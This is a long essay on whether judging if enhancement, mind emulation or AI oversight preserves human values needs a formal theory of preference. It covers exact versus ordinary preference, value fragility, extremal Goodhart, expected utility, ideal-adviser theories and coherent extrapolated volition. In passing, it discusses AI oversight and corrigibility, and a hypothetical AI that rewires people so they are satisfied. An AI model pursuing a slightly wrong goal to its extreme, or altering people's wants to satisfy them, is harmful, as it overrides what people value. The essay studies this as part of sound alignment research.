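# Whether judging if an intervention preserves human values requires a formal theory of human preference

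## What the question is and what the terms mean

Several proposals for the long-term future would change human minds or who makes decisions for people, for example by making humans more intelligent, copying their minds into computers, or having them supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Supporters recommend each of these partly because they think it would preserve human values. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what someone would need to know to make that claim. Some think nobody can be confident of it without a formal theory of preference, a mathematical account of what a person's preference is and how it follows from facts about that person. Others think people can judge well enough by other means, such as testing the result, supervising it, or proceeding with caution.

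Suppose a treatment makes a medical researcher much more capable. Before it, she cared most about curing one childhood disease, and she kept her weekends for her family. A year later she has left medicine for pure mathematics, sees her family less, and says she has never been surer of her choices. The treatment may have changed her values. Or she may always have cared most about understanding difficult things, taken up medicine because it was the hardest subject she could follow at the time, and only now recognised this. Asking her will not settle which explanation is right, because she will approve of her new life either way, whether she judges it by new values or by old ones she now understands better. A letter she wrote before the treatment will not settle it either, since she might have objected to the mathematics in both cases. To choose between the explanations, an observer needs some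 standard besides her present approval and her past plans. The dispute is about how precise that standard has to be.

An *intervention* is any change to people, or to how others decide for them, whose effect on values is in question. It is *value-preserving* if the people or systems in charge afterwards still pursue what people valued before.

### Enhancement, emulation and oversight

An *enhancement* is a change to a brain, or to a computer model of one, meant to make the person more capable. Coffee is a weak example, but the proposals at issue are drugs, implants, genetic changes or software edits strong enough to let someone do research that nobody can do now. The doctors who treated the researcher wanted to change her abilities but not her aims. They may have succeeded, since a person might be able to become much cleverer with little effect on what they want. But some traits, such as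 patience, curiosity and tolerance for boredom, affect both how well she works and what she wants to work on.

An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers what would follow if people learned to model small units of the brain and could move themselves into computers before anyone had built an AI as capable as a human. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes away from biology: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning the brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing the processes that run there. Emulation and enhancement may therefore arrive together, but judging whether they preserve values is a different task for each. An emulation succeeds if the copy wants what the original wanted, while an enhancement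 has to change something about the person without changing her values.

*Oversight* is an arrangement in which people, or systems acting for them, check and correct what an AI does. It does not alter human brains. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgement the AI should follow. Overseeing an AI is easier if it is *corrigible*, meaning that it helps its overseers correct it and does not resist. Human values are still at stake because power shifts from people to the AI. If an AI runs a laboratory or a ministry, what happens there depends on how the AI acts and on how well the overseer can judge its work. An overseer who approves a plan she does not understand may lose something she cares about, even though nobody's values have changed.

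An overseer cannot check everything, and developers also use *value learning*, in which an AI infers what people value from what they do, say or approve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the main methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and searches for a *reward function* that would explain it, meaning a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much someone wants it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers from an AI, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the AI to give answers that score highly. Both methods assume that people choose, at least approximately, what they prefer.

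*Value drift* is change in values over time that someone holding the earlier values would not endorse. A short-tempered man who hopes to become patient, and does, has not drifted, because he wanted the change. Drift can also happen to a population in which no individual changes. Hanson argued that fast and cheap copying of emulations could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again, and that most of the resulting population would value life even when it was hard or short. Each copy could have the same values as its original, and the mix of values in the population would still shift if some originals had far more copies than others.

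### Two senses of "preference"

Much of the research on making AI act in accordance with human values leaves "values" undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers from this field for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. They built their sample outwards from four much-cited papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it may overstate how common the substitution is. They also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure deserves little weight because the people classifying the papers agreed with one another on that question only about half the time.

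Replacing "values" with "preferences" does not make things clearer, because people mean different things by "preference". In everyday speech, and in most of economics and psychology, a person's preferences are her current likes, wants and choices. These are her *ordinary preferences*. They can be inconsistent or depend on how a question is worded, and they change with age, company and information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often construct their preferences when they choose, based on underlying reasons and values, so a record of choices may miss much of what a person cares about.

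Some writers on AI instead use "preference" to mean a single fixed standard for ranking outcomes, the one a person would endorse if she knew all the relevant facts and had as long as she needed to reflect on them. This is her *exact preference*. She may have little idea what it contains, and her ordinary preferences are at best evidence about it, as a student's answers are evidence about the correct solution to a problem. Although the standard itself is fixed, it might rank a future in which people revise their opinions through their own efforts above one in which they keep their present opinions for ever.

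The researcher's ordinary preferences have changed, since she used to want to do medicine and now wants to do mathematics. Whether her exact preference has changed is unknown. If it always ranked a life of mathematics highest, the treatment brought her wants closer to it. If it ranked the cure highest, there are two possibilities. Her exact preference may be the same while her wants have moved away from it, in which case a longer talk with her might correct the mistake. Or the treatment may have altered her so deeply that she would now endorse a different standard even on full reflection. Talking would then not change her back, because she would not be mistaken by her own standard.

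People who use "preference" in different senses easily misunderstand each other. Suppose one person says that preferences change all the time and that hardly anyone minds, since she is glad to have lost the tastes she had at fifteen. Another replies that a preference is precisely what a person would never want to change. These remarks can both be true, because the first is about ordinary preferences and the second is about exact preference. Two participants in the 2010 online exchange that raised the question of emulation and formal theories argued in this way for some time before one of them proposed separate labels. The choice of sense also determines which interventions count as value-preserving. If an intervention had to keep every ordinary preference, a good book that changed its reader's tastes would not qualify, but if it had to keep only exact preference, it could replace nearly everything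 a person wants from day to day and still qualify.

People may also have no exact preference. *Secrets of the eliminati*, an essay on whether goals and preferences are real, denies that there are true preferences at all. On this view, a person has different tendencies in different situations, and "preference" is what appears when someone tries to sort them into categories. A less drastic worry is that reflection would not lead to a single standard. Suppose that the researcher, before her treatment, would choose medicine over teaching, teaching over mathematics, and mathematics over medicine when offered two careers at a time. No ranking fits all three choices. Discarding any one of them leaves a consistent ranking, but which career comes first depends on which choice she discards. Enough thought might show her which one to discard, or the result might depend on which pair she happened to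 think about first. Her preferences may also have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a person may hold values that she cannot measure on a common scale, and then neither of two options is better for her, but they are not equal either.

Someone who doubts that exact preferences exist can still ask whether the treatment preserved the researcher's values, but the question has to mean something looser, such as whether the projects and people that mattered most to the researcher still matter to her, or whether her new wants came about in a way she would have accepted.

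### Three meanings of "formal theory"

The demand for a formal theory of preference is ambiguous too. At its most modest, it can mean a definition of what kind of mathematical object a preference is. The best-known example is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's choices among gambles obey certain axioms of consistency, there is a function *U* such that she prefers gamble *A* to gamble *B* exactly when the expected value of *U* is higher for *A*. A theory could instead use an incomplete ranking of outcomes, several numbers for each outcome, or a ranking of the person's possible courses of action. None of these definitions describes a particular person's preferences, so a doctor who knew that the researcher's preference was a utility function would still not know which one.

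A more ambitious theory gives a procedure for deriving a person's preference from facts about her, such as her choices, her statements or the structure of her brain. Inverse reinforcement learning is a simple example, but it yields a reward function that explains behaviour, which may not be what the person would endorse on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, sketches a procedure meant to derive exact preference. To decide the researcher's case this way, someone would apply the procedure to her as she was before the treatment and as she is now, and compare the results.

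The most ambitious meaning is a complete written statement of how a person ranks every outcome. This is much larger than a procedure for deriving the person's preference. The standard definition of pi fixes all of its digits, and people can prove theorems about pi, though nobody will ever write all the digits down. Similarly, a correct procedure could settle what someone's preference is while most of its content remained unknown, even to people who had the procedure.

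Confusing these meanings leads to bad arguments on both sides. The objection that human values are too complicated to write down is a good reply to a demand for their full content, but it doesn't rule out finding a procedure. Economists have had a definition of utility for decades, but no one has learned from it how to check whether a treatment preserved a patient's values.

### Four strengths of judgement

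Anyone who says that an intervention preserves values also claims some degree of assurance. The strongest degree is *proof*, which means deducing from stated assumptions about the person and the intervention that her values are the same afterwards. The conclusion is then only as doubtful as the assumptions, which might be very doubtful for a living brain.

*High confidence* means having strong evidence that failure is very unlikely, and some understanding of which cases that evidence covers, even if safety cannot be deduced. Engineers can have this kind of confidence in a bridge, and regulators in a vaccine. The researcher's doctors would have it if, for example, they had good reason to think that the treatment changed the values of fewer than one patient in a thousand. But they could hardly count the failures without a way to tell a patient whose values had changed from one who had come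 to understand herself better.

A *ranking* of one option above another requires less in one respect, because it can be made without knowing whether either option is safe. A patient's doctors might have good grounds for thinking that a slow treatment with pauses is less likely to alter her values than a fast one, even if they have no idea whether either would leave them intact. That may be all the information she needs if she must choose between the two, but it is not enough if she could refuse both.

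*Detecting gross loss* means noticing that something has gone badly wrong. If the researcher no longer minded whether her children were in pain, her friends could see without a theory that she had lost something that mattered to her. Some research on oversight aims for about this level of detection. In a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, Burns and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, there is "no need to solve human values" before people can align a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes. A check for gross loss can miss small losses, and the researcher could easily pass it while her doctors remained unsure about the mathematics.

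Because "formal theory" has three meanings here and judgement has four strengths, the question whether judging requires a theory is twelve questions, and their answers may differ. A proof that an intervention preserves exact preference must define exact preference, since nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined term. But the proof may not require the full content of that preference. A programmer can show that two identical programs will give the same output for the same input without knowing what the output will be. Whether high confidence requires a procedure is much less clear, because people are often confident without a theory, and sometimes wrongly. Much of the dispute is about this question. One can consistently hold that a proof would need both a definition and a procedure, that the researcher's friends need neither to notice a disaster, and that the cases in between depend on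 the intervention.

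## The argument that confidence requires a theory

The dispute took its present shape in March 2010, when a contributor to an online forum proposed that people worried about dangerous AI should work on brain emulation. Many on the forum favoured building Friendly AI, their name for an AI designed from the start to act on human preference, but the contributor feared that this might take longer than humanity had. Emulation seemed faster because humans are already fairly stable and sane, and engineers would only need to make some of them faster and then smarter. The contributor imagined a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people living as emulations. If a few turned out to be dangerous, the others could restrain them.

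A defender of this plan then argued with two critics. The defender accepted that people's values would change as they became smarter, but did not see this as a fault. The defender held that what people really want is whatever they would want after becoming smarter and thinking for longer, so the simplest way to find out is to make them smarter and look. One critic replied that it may be possible to make people smarter without changing their preference much, but that without a formal theory nobody can strongly believe this about any given intervention. Both critics used "preference" to mean exact preference. The other critic supplied most of the reasons for their position, which follow.

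1. A person's exact preference holds a great deal of detail.
2. Losing even a little of that detail matters a lot.
3. Nobody can hold constant something they cannot define.
4. Rules of thumb about preference fail in new conditions.
5. So, without a formal theory of preference, nobody can strongly believe that any given intervention preserves it.

If preference is detailed and every detail matters, an intervention must be very precise to count as value-preserving. Doctors might try to reach that precision by measuring preference, but then they need to define what they are measuring. They might instead look for familiar signs that the patient is still the same person, but those signs could mislead them once the patient is far outside ordinary human experience. The argument has a gap, because a process such as exact copying can preserve something that nobody has measured or defined.

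### Whether preference is detailed

People care about many things, and most attempts to reduce them all to one leave something out. But the brain's complexity is weaker evidence that human preferences are complex than it seems, because much of what happens in the brain may be irrelevant to what a person would endorse on reflection. Someone with Tourette's syndrome, for example, may curse at random without preferring a world with more cursing. Some people also hold simple moral views. A classical utilitarian thinks that only total happiness matters, and if she would still think so after full reflection, an exact description of her preference may be quite short.

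But the critics' conclusion is only about confidence, so they don't need to be sure that preference is detailed. Suppose there is a one in five chance that preference is detailed and easily damaged, and that a treatment would then damage it half the time. The chance of damage is at least one in ten. For a doctor who wanted that chance to be below one in a thousand, this is at least a hundred times her limit, even though preference is probably simpler or tougher than the critics believe.

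### How much a small loss costs

The best-known case for the second premise is *Value is Fragile*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Yudkowsky holds that human value has several dimensions and that losing one can leave the future worthless. People without boredom might replay a single perfected experience for eternity. People with no wish for contact with reality might live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A civilisation without consciousness could flourish with nobody in it to enjoy anything. He sometimes goes further and suggests that small random changes to an exact specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of what an AI built from it.

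Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith cites, points out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Each one removes something entirely. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and its value is the geometric mean of the amounts of each:

*V* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*₁₀)^(1/10)

An AI has a fixed budget to divide among the ten, and equal shares are best. If the AI leaves one out, *V* is zero however much it spends on the other nine. If it includes all ten but gives one of them half its share and another one and a half times its share, *V* falls by only about 3%, since (0.5 × 1.5)^(1/10) is about 0.97. If value were the ordinary average of the ten amounts, leaving one out would not lower *V*, because the same money would do as much good elsewhere. Whether a small error is disastrous therefore depends on whether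 the things people value can replace one another, and on whether the error deletes one of them or only gets its weight wrong. A treatment that made the medical researcher somewhat more patient would be an error of weight, while one that left her unable to be bored might be a deletion.

Another, more general argument for fragility is what writers on AI call extremal Goodhart. Two standards for ranking outcomes, one correct and one slightly wrong, may agree about nearly all the choices people ordinarily face. A modest search through those choices will find something that is good by both. A very powerful search covers far more possibilities, including arrangements of the world that nobody has imagined, where the two standards may be unrelated. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong standard may then be no better, by the correct one, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith does not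 regard this argument as airtight and notes that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

Carlsmith also shows that, if nothing limits the argument, it applies to differences between humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a pleasant life in an illusion, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be worthless. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who care only about reducing suffering) share many habits of thought, yet with unlimited power the former would fill the universe with bliss and the latter might prefer it empty. The same reasoning applies to one person over time. Someone who reads a book, falls in love or even has indigestion may never have quite the same values again, and would have to regard her later self as a threat to everything she cares about. Carlsmith does not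 accept this conclusion and takes it as a reason to question the assumptions behind it. He thinks that many people would do far better with such power than an AI with arbitrary goals would. The conclusion could be avoided if people's values would converge after enough reflection, but he calls that a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

The second premise is thus most plausible when a single agent has enormous power and pursues one standard without limit. One enhanced researcher among eight billion people is not in that position. The 2010 plan came closer, since its supporters hoped that emulations would eventually become, or build, something far more powerful than any human institution. But fragility is an even greater problem for the critics' project, because a machine that uses a formal account of preference to choose its actions is the kind of agent that would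 pursue a slightly wrong standard to its extreme.

### Health, fairness and other undefined things

Taken literally, the third premise is too strong, because it implies that people can hold constant only what they can define. People maintain friendships and keep soup from getting too salty without defining friendship or saltiness. Doctors can tell whether a patient is as healthy after an operation as before it, though they have no formal definition of health. People also recognise that a judge who takes bribes is unfair, though philosophers have argued about the definition of fairness for more than two thousand years.

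The critics' best answer is that informal judgements of health depend on conditions that a powerful enhancement would remove. Doctors have seen many patients, so they know which signs go with recovery. They can also wait, and if they were wrong, the patient will get worse. Their own idea of health does not change when the patient takes a pill. After a new and radical treatment of the researcher's mind, there would be few earlier cases to compare with hers, and perhaps no later event would expose a mistake. The treatment would also have altered the researcher herself, who knows most about her values.

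The history of medicine partly supports both sides. For centuries doctors told the living from the dead by breath and heartbeat, and hardly needed a definition of death. Then ventilators began to keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed new criteria based on the brain. A reliable rule of thumb had failed in new conditions, as the fourth premise predicts. But doctors repaired it through argument and clinical experience, without a mathematical theory of life. They could do this because the failure was visible, whereas nobody would notice the failure if a treatment changed someone's values while every familiar sign stayed normal.

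The third premise should therefore be replaced with the weaker claim that nobody can deliberately hold something constant if they cannot detect changes in it. Detecting changes may or may not require a definition. The argument then depends mainly on the fourth premise, and on whether the available ways of detecting a change in preference would still work after the intervention.

### Rules of thumb in new conditions

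Carlsmith quotes an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander that explains why such methods might fail. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Further on, the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems are similar. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. But if each pursued their principles to the limit, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns for ever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

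The researcher's friends could check whether she still keeps her promises and comforts her children, and she might pass every test even though her exact preference had changed. Many different preferences would lead to the same behaviour in the situations her friends know how to test, and would lead to different behaviour only in situations that she could reach with her new abilities and that her friends might not understand.

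This is a good reason for doubt about large changes, but a much weaker one for doubt about small changes. A drug that made an average student as quick as the cleverest person in her class would make her no quicker than people whose values her friends already know how to judge. One of the critics accepted that people could avoid drift by making almost no improvement, but thought that any improvement large enough to be useful would go beyond what rules of thumb could handle. That claim about where the limit lies needs evidence about particular enhancements, and without it the word "any" in the conclusion is too strong.

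A theory of preference would face a similar difficulty. People would want to test it on cases they could judge for themselves before relying on it in cases they could not. If an AI equipped with the theory told someone that he really wanted to kill his father, he would have to decide whether he had learned something about himself or found an error in the theory. The critics can reply that theories often extend to new conditions better than rules of thumb do. A farmer's sayings about the weather may fail in another country, but physicists could calculate a path to the Moon before anyone had been there, because they knew why their equations worked on Earth. It is unknown whether a theory of preference would extend to new cases as physics did or fail as the farmer's sayings might.

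### The defender's replies

The defender of emulation conceded that it might go horribly wrong, but argued that people deciding what to work on had to know how likely that was, and that the critics had shown only that failure was possible. This complaint is fair, because "We cannot be confident that the treatment is safe" does not imply "the treatment is probably unsafe", and someone who knew nothing about the treatment could assert the first as easily as an expert. The critics answered that estimating the chance of failure requires some account of what failure is. They were right, but a rough account may be enough for a rough estimate. People estimate the chance that a marriage will fail without a formal theory of marriage. Neither side could say how to settle the probability, and in the end they agreed only that whoever ran emulations should understand the problem of preserving preference.

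The defender also thought that humans could guide their own moral progress. Human values have changed over the centuries, few people regret it, and a fixed set of preferences at the centre of everything might be worse. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on how developers of very capable AI should use their power, illustrates the worry by asking readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. The critics accepted that progress matters but denied that this counted against them, since an exact preference can itself favour progress. One of them compared such a preference to a computer program whose text never changes but whose behaviour keeps surprising the people who run it. The critics wanted to build a tool that would make things develop as people wished, without fixing people's own wants, and people might well wish to go on changing.

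This answers the charge that the critics wanted to freeze morality, but it does not show that humans need such a tool. The historical record is hard to use either way, because people today approve of how values have changed since Rome but would probably approve of whatever values they had inherited, just as the researcher approves of her new life whichever explanation of it is true. Better evidence would be cases in which people accepted a moral change for reasons they already recognised. Some slaveholders, for example, freed their slaves because they came to believe that their own religion required it. Such cases suggest that human moral change is not random, but they involve people with ordinary human brains, and the critics' doubt is about what happens when the brains change too.

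The defender's most constructive proposal was successive approximation. People would make their best guess at what they fundamentally want, alter themselves a little in that direction with extreme caution, and then, being slightly wiser, make a better guess. Mathematicians often use such methods. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can start with a guess of 1.5, divide 2 by it, and average the guess and the result. This gives about 1.4167, and repeating the step gives about 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. The method works because every step uses the same number 2. If each step also changed the 2 a little, the guesses might still converge, but not on the square root of 2.

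Self-modification risks being like the altered calculation, because the person who judges the second step is the product of the first. One critic argued that either each later change is as much of a gamble as the first, and people may lose part of what they value at every step, or the later changes consist of working out the formal theory after all. In the second case, emulation might still be worthwhile if the emulations' contribution to the theory outweighed what the first step had lost. The defender had suggested keeping a large and varied population as a safeguard, so that others could correct individuals who went astray. That would help if people changed in different ways, but less if the same enhancement changed them all in the same direction. A further question is whether errors in values tend to grow or to correct themselves.

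Finally, a theory might arrive too late. If someone else is about to build a dangerous AI, a route that risks some drift may be better than a theoretically safe one that is unfinished, and the defender was willing to accept a small loss of value to avoid a catastrophe. The critics doubted that emulation would buy time. Emulated people would run faster but be no saner, so they could speed up the building of dangerous AI as well as research on safe AI. Another participant suggested that emulation might instead allow a single authority to control the pace of AI development everywhere, and its members could then spend billions of subjective years designing safe AI. The main critic agreed that this could work if someone prevented other uses of the technology, but thought that might be impossible. Urgency can be a reason to act without confidence, but it doesn't increase confidence, so the critics'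 conclusion can be true even if emulation is the best available gamble.

### Understanding, proof and better uses

The defender admitted that human moral progress would not be "provably" friendly and asked how likely it was to be friendly in fact. One critic objected to the word "provably", saying that the critics were asking people to work out what was going on in any detail at all, not holding emulation to the standard of a mathematical theorem.

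Engineers trust a bridge because they know which forces act on it and how its materials behave, so they can work out which tests are relevant. Someone who had only noticed that earlier bridges stood would not know whether one twice as long would stand. Similarly, a doctor who understood how a treatment affected the parts of the brain involved in motivation would have more reason for confidence than one who had only interviewed the first few patients.

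If the critics claim only that confidence requires understanding, they still need to show why that understanding must take the form of a formal theory. Doctors learned what infection was and how to prevent it without a formal definition of health, and a person could likewise understand a great deal about an enhancement without a mathematical account of preference. One critic compared preference to a magical concept, something that exists only in the mind of the person using it. Doctors can look for bacteria under a microscope, but nobody knows what to look for in a brain to find out what its owner would endorse on full reflection. This is a serious reason to demand a formal theory, but it may be temporary, because neuroscientists might learn which brain structures matter before anyone has defined what those structures represent.

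The critic who stated the conclusion added that anyone with a formal theory would have better uses for it than checking enhancements. They could build a machine that used the theory to choose what to do, and so get what people wanted without the risk of altering anyone. If this is right, the case for enhancement as a route to a good future is weak, because the theory needed to trust enhancement would also make it unnecessary.

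That depends on which kind of theory is available. A procedure for deriving a person's whole preference might let engineers build such a machine, if they also knew how to make an AI follow the result. A more limited theory might show only that a particular change to a brain leaves preference unchanged, much as a mechanic can tell that new paint will not affect an engine without being able to build one. Engineers could use that theory to check enhancements but not to build the machine. People might also want to be cleverer for its own sake, and would then need the check even if the machine existed.

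### How far the argument reaches

If all four premises hold, no one can prove that an intervention preserves values without a formal theory, but few people had claimed to have a proof. The argument is really about high confidence. It shows that high confidence requires a formal theory for interventions that take people well beyond the range in which anyone has tested their judgement, provided that "preserves values" means preserving exact preference in nearly all its detail. It does not show this for small changes within the familiar range, or if preserving values requires only that the researcher's main commitments survive.

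Ranking interventions, however, may not require a theory, and the critics made such a ranking themselves. They preferred trying to build a theory over emulation because only the first tries to capture exact preference. This comparison, they said, requires no knowledge of what the preference contains. They conceded that choosing between similar routes, such as emulation and drugs that improve the brain, might require a better formal understanding. Even their own ranking is doubtful, because the attempt to capture preference could fail, and a powerful machine built on a nearly correct theory could do more damage than people who never tried to write one. But if people can make and criticise such rankings without a theory, the argument gives no general reason to reject them.

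It also leaves people able to notice gross loss. The thousand emulations of the original plan could recognise a sociopath among them without a theory, but only if they kept their own judgement. An enhancement that removed the same concern from all of them at once might leave none of them able to notice the loss.

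## What a formal theory of preference would have to supply

With a formal theory of preference, a doctor could replace the opinions of the medical researcher's friends with a calculation. Let *h* be a description of a person, such as a complete scan of her brain, and let *T*(*h*) be the description of her after an intervention *T*. The doctor needs a map *P*, which takes a description of a person and gives her preference. He also needs a distance *d*, which takes two preferences and gives a number that is zero if they are the same and grows as they differ more. The intervention preserves the person's values if

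*d*(*P*(*h*), *P*(*T*(*h*))) is small.

Without *P*, the doctor could only compare the scans. These would differ after any treatment, or after a night's sleep, and the size of a physical difference is a poor guide to its importance. Learning a language alters many connections in the brain but may not change a person's aims, while a small injury could end her concern for other people. Without *d*, the doctor could tell only whether the two preferences were identical. They rarely would be, so nearly every intervention would fail the test, and the doctor could not choose the less damaging of two treatments.

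The two preferences must also be about the same outcomes. After the treatment, the researcher may care a great deal about which of two conjectures is true, even though she could not have understood either one before. The doctor would have to extend the researcher's earlier preference to cover the conjectures or leave them out of the comparison, and leaving them out might hide the largest change.

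### Expected utility theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about utility functions is the usual starting point for *P*. Its axioms concern a person's preferences among gambles.

1. *Completeness*: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if she prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, she prefers *X* to *Z*.
3. *Continuity*: if she prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, there is some chance of *X* (otherwise *Z*) that she finds exactly as good as *Y*.
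4. *Independence*: if she prefers *X* to *Y*, she also prefers a given chance of *X* to the same chance of *Y*, whatever she gets otherwise, provided it is the same in both cases.

If her preferences satisfy all four conditions, she has a utility function *U*, and any other function that represents the same preferences has the form *aU* + *b*, where *a* is positive. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An economist could set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0. The utility of an outcome in between is then the probability *p* at which she finds that outcome exactly as good as a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

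These numbers represent preferences, not pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, took preference as basic and constructed utility to reflect it. Their method restates a person's preferences among gambles as numbers, so *P* would still need some way of getting those preferences from a brain.

Real people also violate the axioms. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, a person first chooses between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and that of five million be 1, and let *u*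 be the utility of one million. The first choice implies that

*u* > 0.89*u* + 0.10, so *u* > 10/11.

The second implies that 0.10 > 0.11*u*, so *u* < 10/11. No utility function fits both. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites Allais as evidence that individual people have incoherent preferences. It also cites Tversky and Kahneman, who found that people reverse their choices when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved.

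For someone who chooses in this way, *P*(*h*) does not exist. As with circular choices between careers, a theorist could discard one choice as a mistake, but the result would depend on which one. This is a problem for the test because a treatment that made her more consistent would give her a utility function afterwards, and the doctor would have no earlier one to compare it with. *P* could instead give a set of utility functions, or an incomplete ranking for people whose values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether people or AI systems ought to meet the standard of expected utility theory at all.

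### Ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

Another way to deal with inconsistent choices is to ask what the person would want if she corrected her mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful machine. They argue that a machine with the simpler goal of satisfying human desires could probably do better by rewiring people to be satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building them a utopia. The test at the start of this section would detect the rewiring, because it compares people's new desires with their old ones instead of checking whether the new ones are satisfied.

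Philosophers call the best-known theories of this kind *ideal-adviser theories*. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The adviser chooses for the actual person because the two have different needs. For example, a fully informed researcher would have no use for a textbook, but might want her ordinary self to read one. The theory takes the person and all the relevant facts as inputs and gives the adviser's recommendations as outputs. To turn this into *P*, someone would have to specify how to construct the adviser.

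David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no such adviser. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like for the person living it, but some lives depend on ignorance. An Amish woman who knows nothing of other ways to live has experiences that someone with full information cannot have. The adviser might try the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect her response to the later ones. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But her reaction to so many memories at once might depend on how they returned, and it is unclear why that reaction should settle which life is best.

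Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person who could appreciate every possible life would have a very different character from the person she was advising, so the person being advised might have no reason to accept the advice. This is a serious problem for the test, because an adviser who fully understood mathematics, medicine and parenthood might differ from the untreated researcher at least as much as the treated researcher does. A doctor who used the adviser to define the researcher's preference would be assuming that turning the researcher into the adviser preserved her values, while doubting that the treatment did.

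In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man who wants a diamond and asks for one of two boxes because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. In a sense the man wants the other box, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his *volition*. To find it in harder cases, an AI would combine a readout of the man's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, with everything else it knew, and work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. The man might, for example, decide to kill someone out of hatred while believing he is doing it to protect others. If he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the decision once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of his volition.

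Yudkowsky does not specify the central step, in which the AI does "something complicated" with its knowledge of the man to produce his volition. He warns that calling this step extrapolation guarantees nothing, since someone could use the same word for imagining the man replaced by a potted plant and interpreting the waving of its leaves. He suggests three quantities to describe the result. *Spread* is the unpredictability in what the person would come to want, *muddle* is the self-contradiction in it, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. He calls all three ad hoc and expected to replace them. This distance compares a person with his own extrapolation, whereas the *d* of the test compares one preference with another. Spread would be useful to the doctor, since a large spread would mean that *P* gives no definite answer for this patient.

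The full proposal combines the volitions of everyone alive, but the test needs only the part that concerns one person. That part is circular. Yudkowsky counts having more neurons, or generally thinking smarter, as part of thinking faster. The researcher's treatment was also meant to improve her thinking in this way, so anyone who says that the extrapolation finds *her* preference already assumes that some enhancements preserve it. This circularity need not defeat the proposal, since the extrapolation could proceed by steps that she would readily accept if someone explained them, but these steps could go wrong in the same way as successive approximation. Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, a related proposal, describes the imagined deliberation more exactly.

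A definition can also make the test trivial. If *P*(*h*) means "what *h* will want after *this* treatment", in the spirit of the 2010 defence of emulation, every treatment passes, including one that leaves people wanting only to lie on the ground. *P* has to identify a preference independently of the intervention the doctor is checking.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described in more detail how one might get from a brain to a utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents his agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI infers most of what a person prefers, but people have to build in the correct assumptions.

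Armstrong starts from a person's mental models, because behaviour alone cannot show which of her actions are mistakes. When she imagines being rich instead of poor, or walking down an alley and being mugged, she compares two situations that differ in one respect and judges one better. Armstrong calls each such judgement a *partial preference* and weights it by how strongly she holds it. She has made few of these comparisons at any one time, so the AI also estimates how she would answer short hypothetical questions. It avoids long persuasive questions because they might create a preference she didn't already have. It gives less weight to her judgements about extreme situations, where her ordinary concepts may no longer apply.

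The AI then extends each partial preference to cover more situations and combines them into one utility function for the person at that time. Preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less selfish, raise or lower the weights of the others. Armstrong adds some preferences together, but for others, especially those about what kind of person someone is, he suggests an approximate minimum. For example, suppose one future scores 0.9 for the researcher's work and 0.1 for her family, and another scores 0.5 for each. Adding the scores gives 1 for both futures, but taking the minimum gives 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which makes the second much better.

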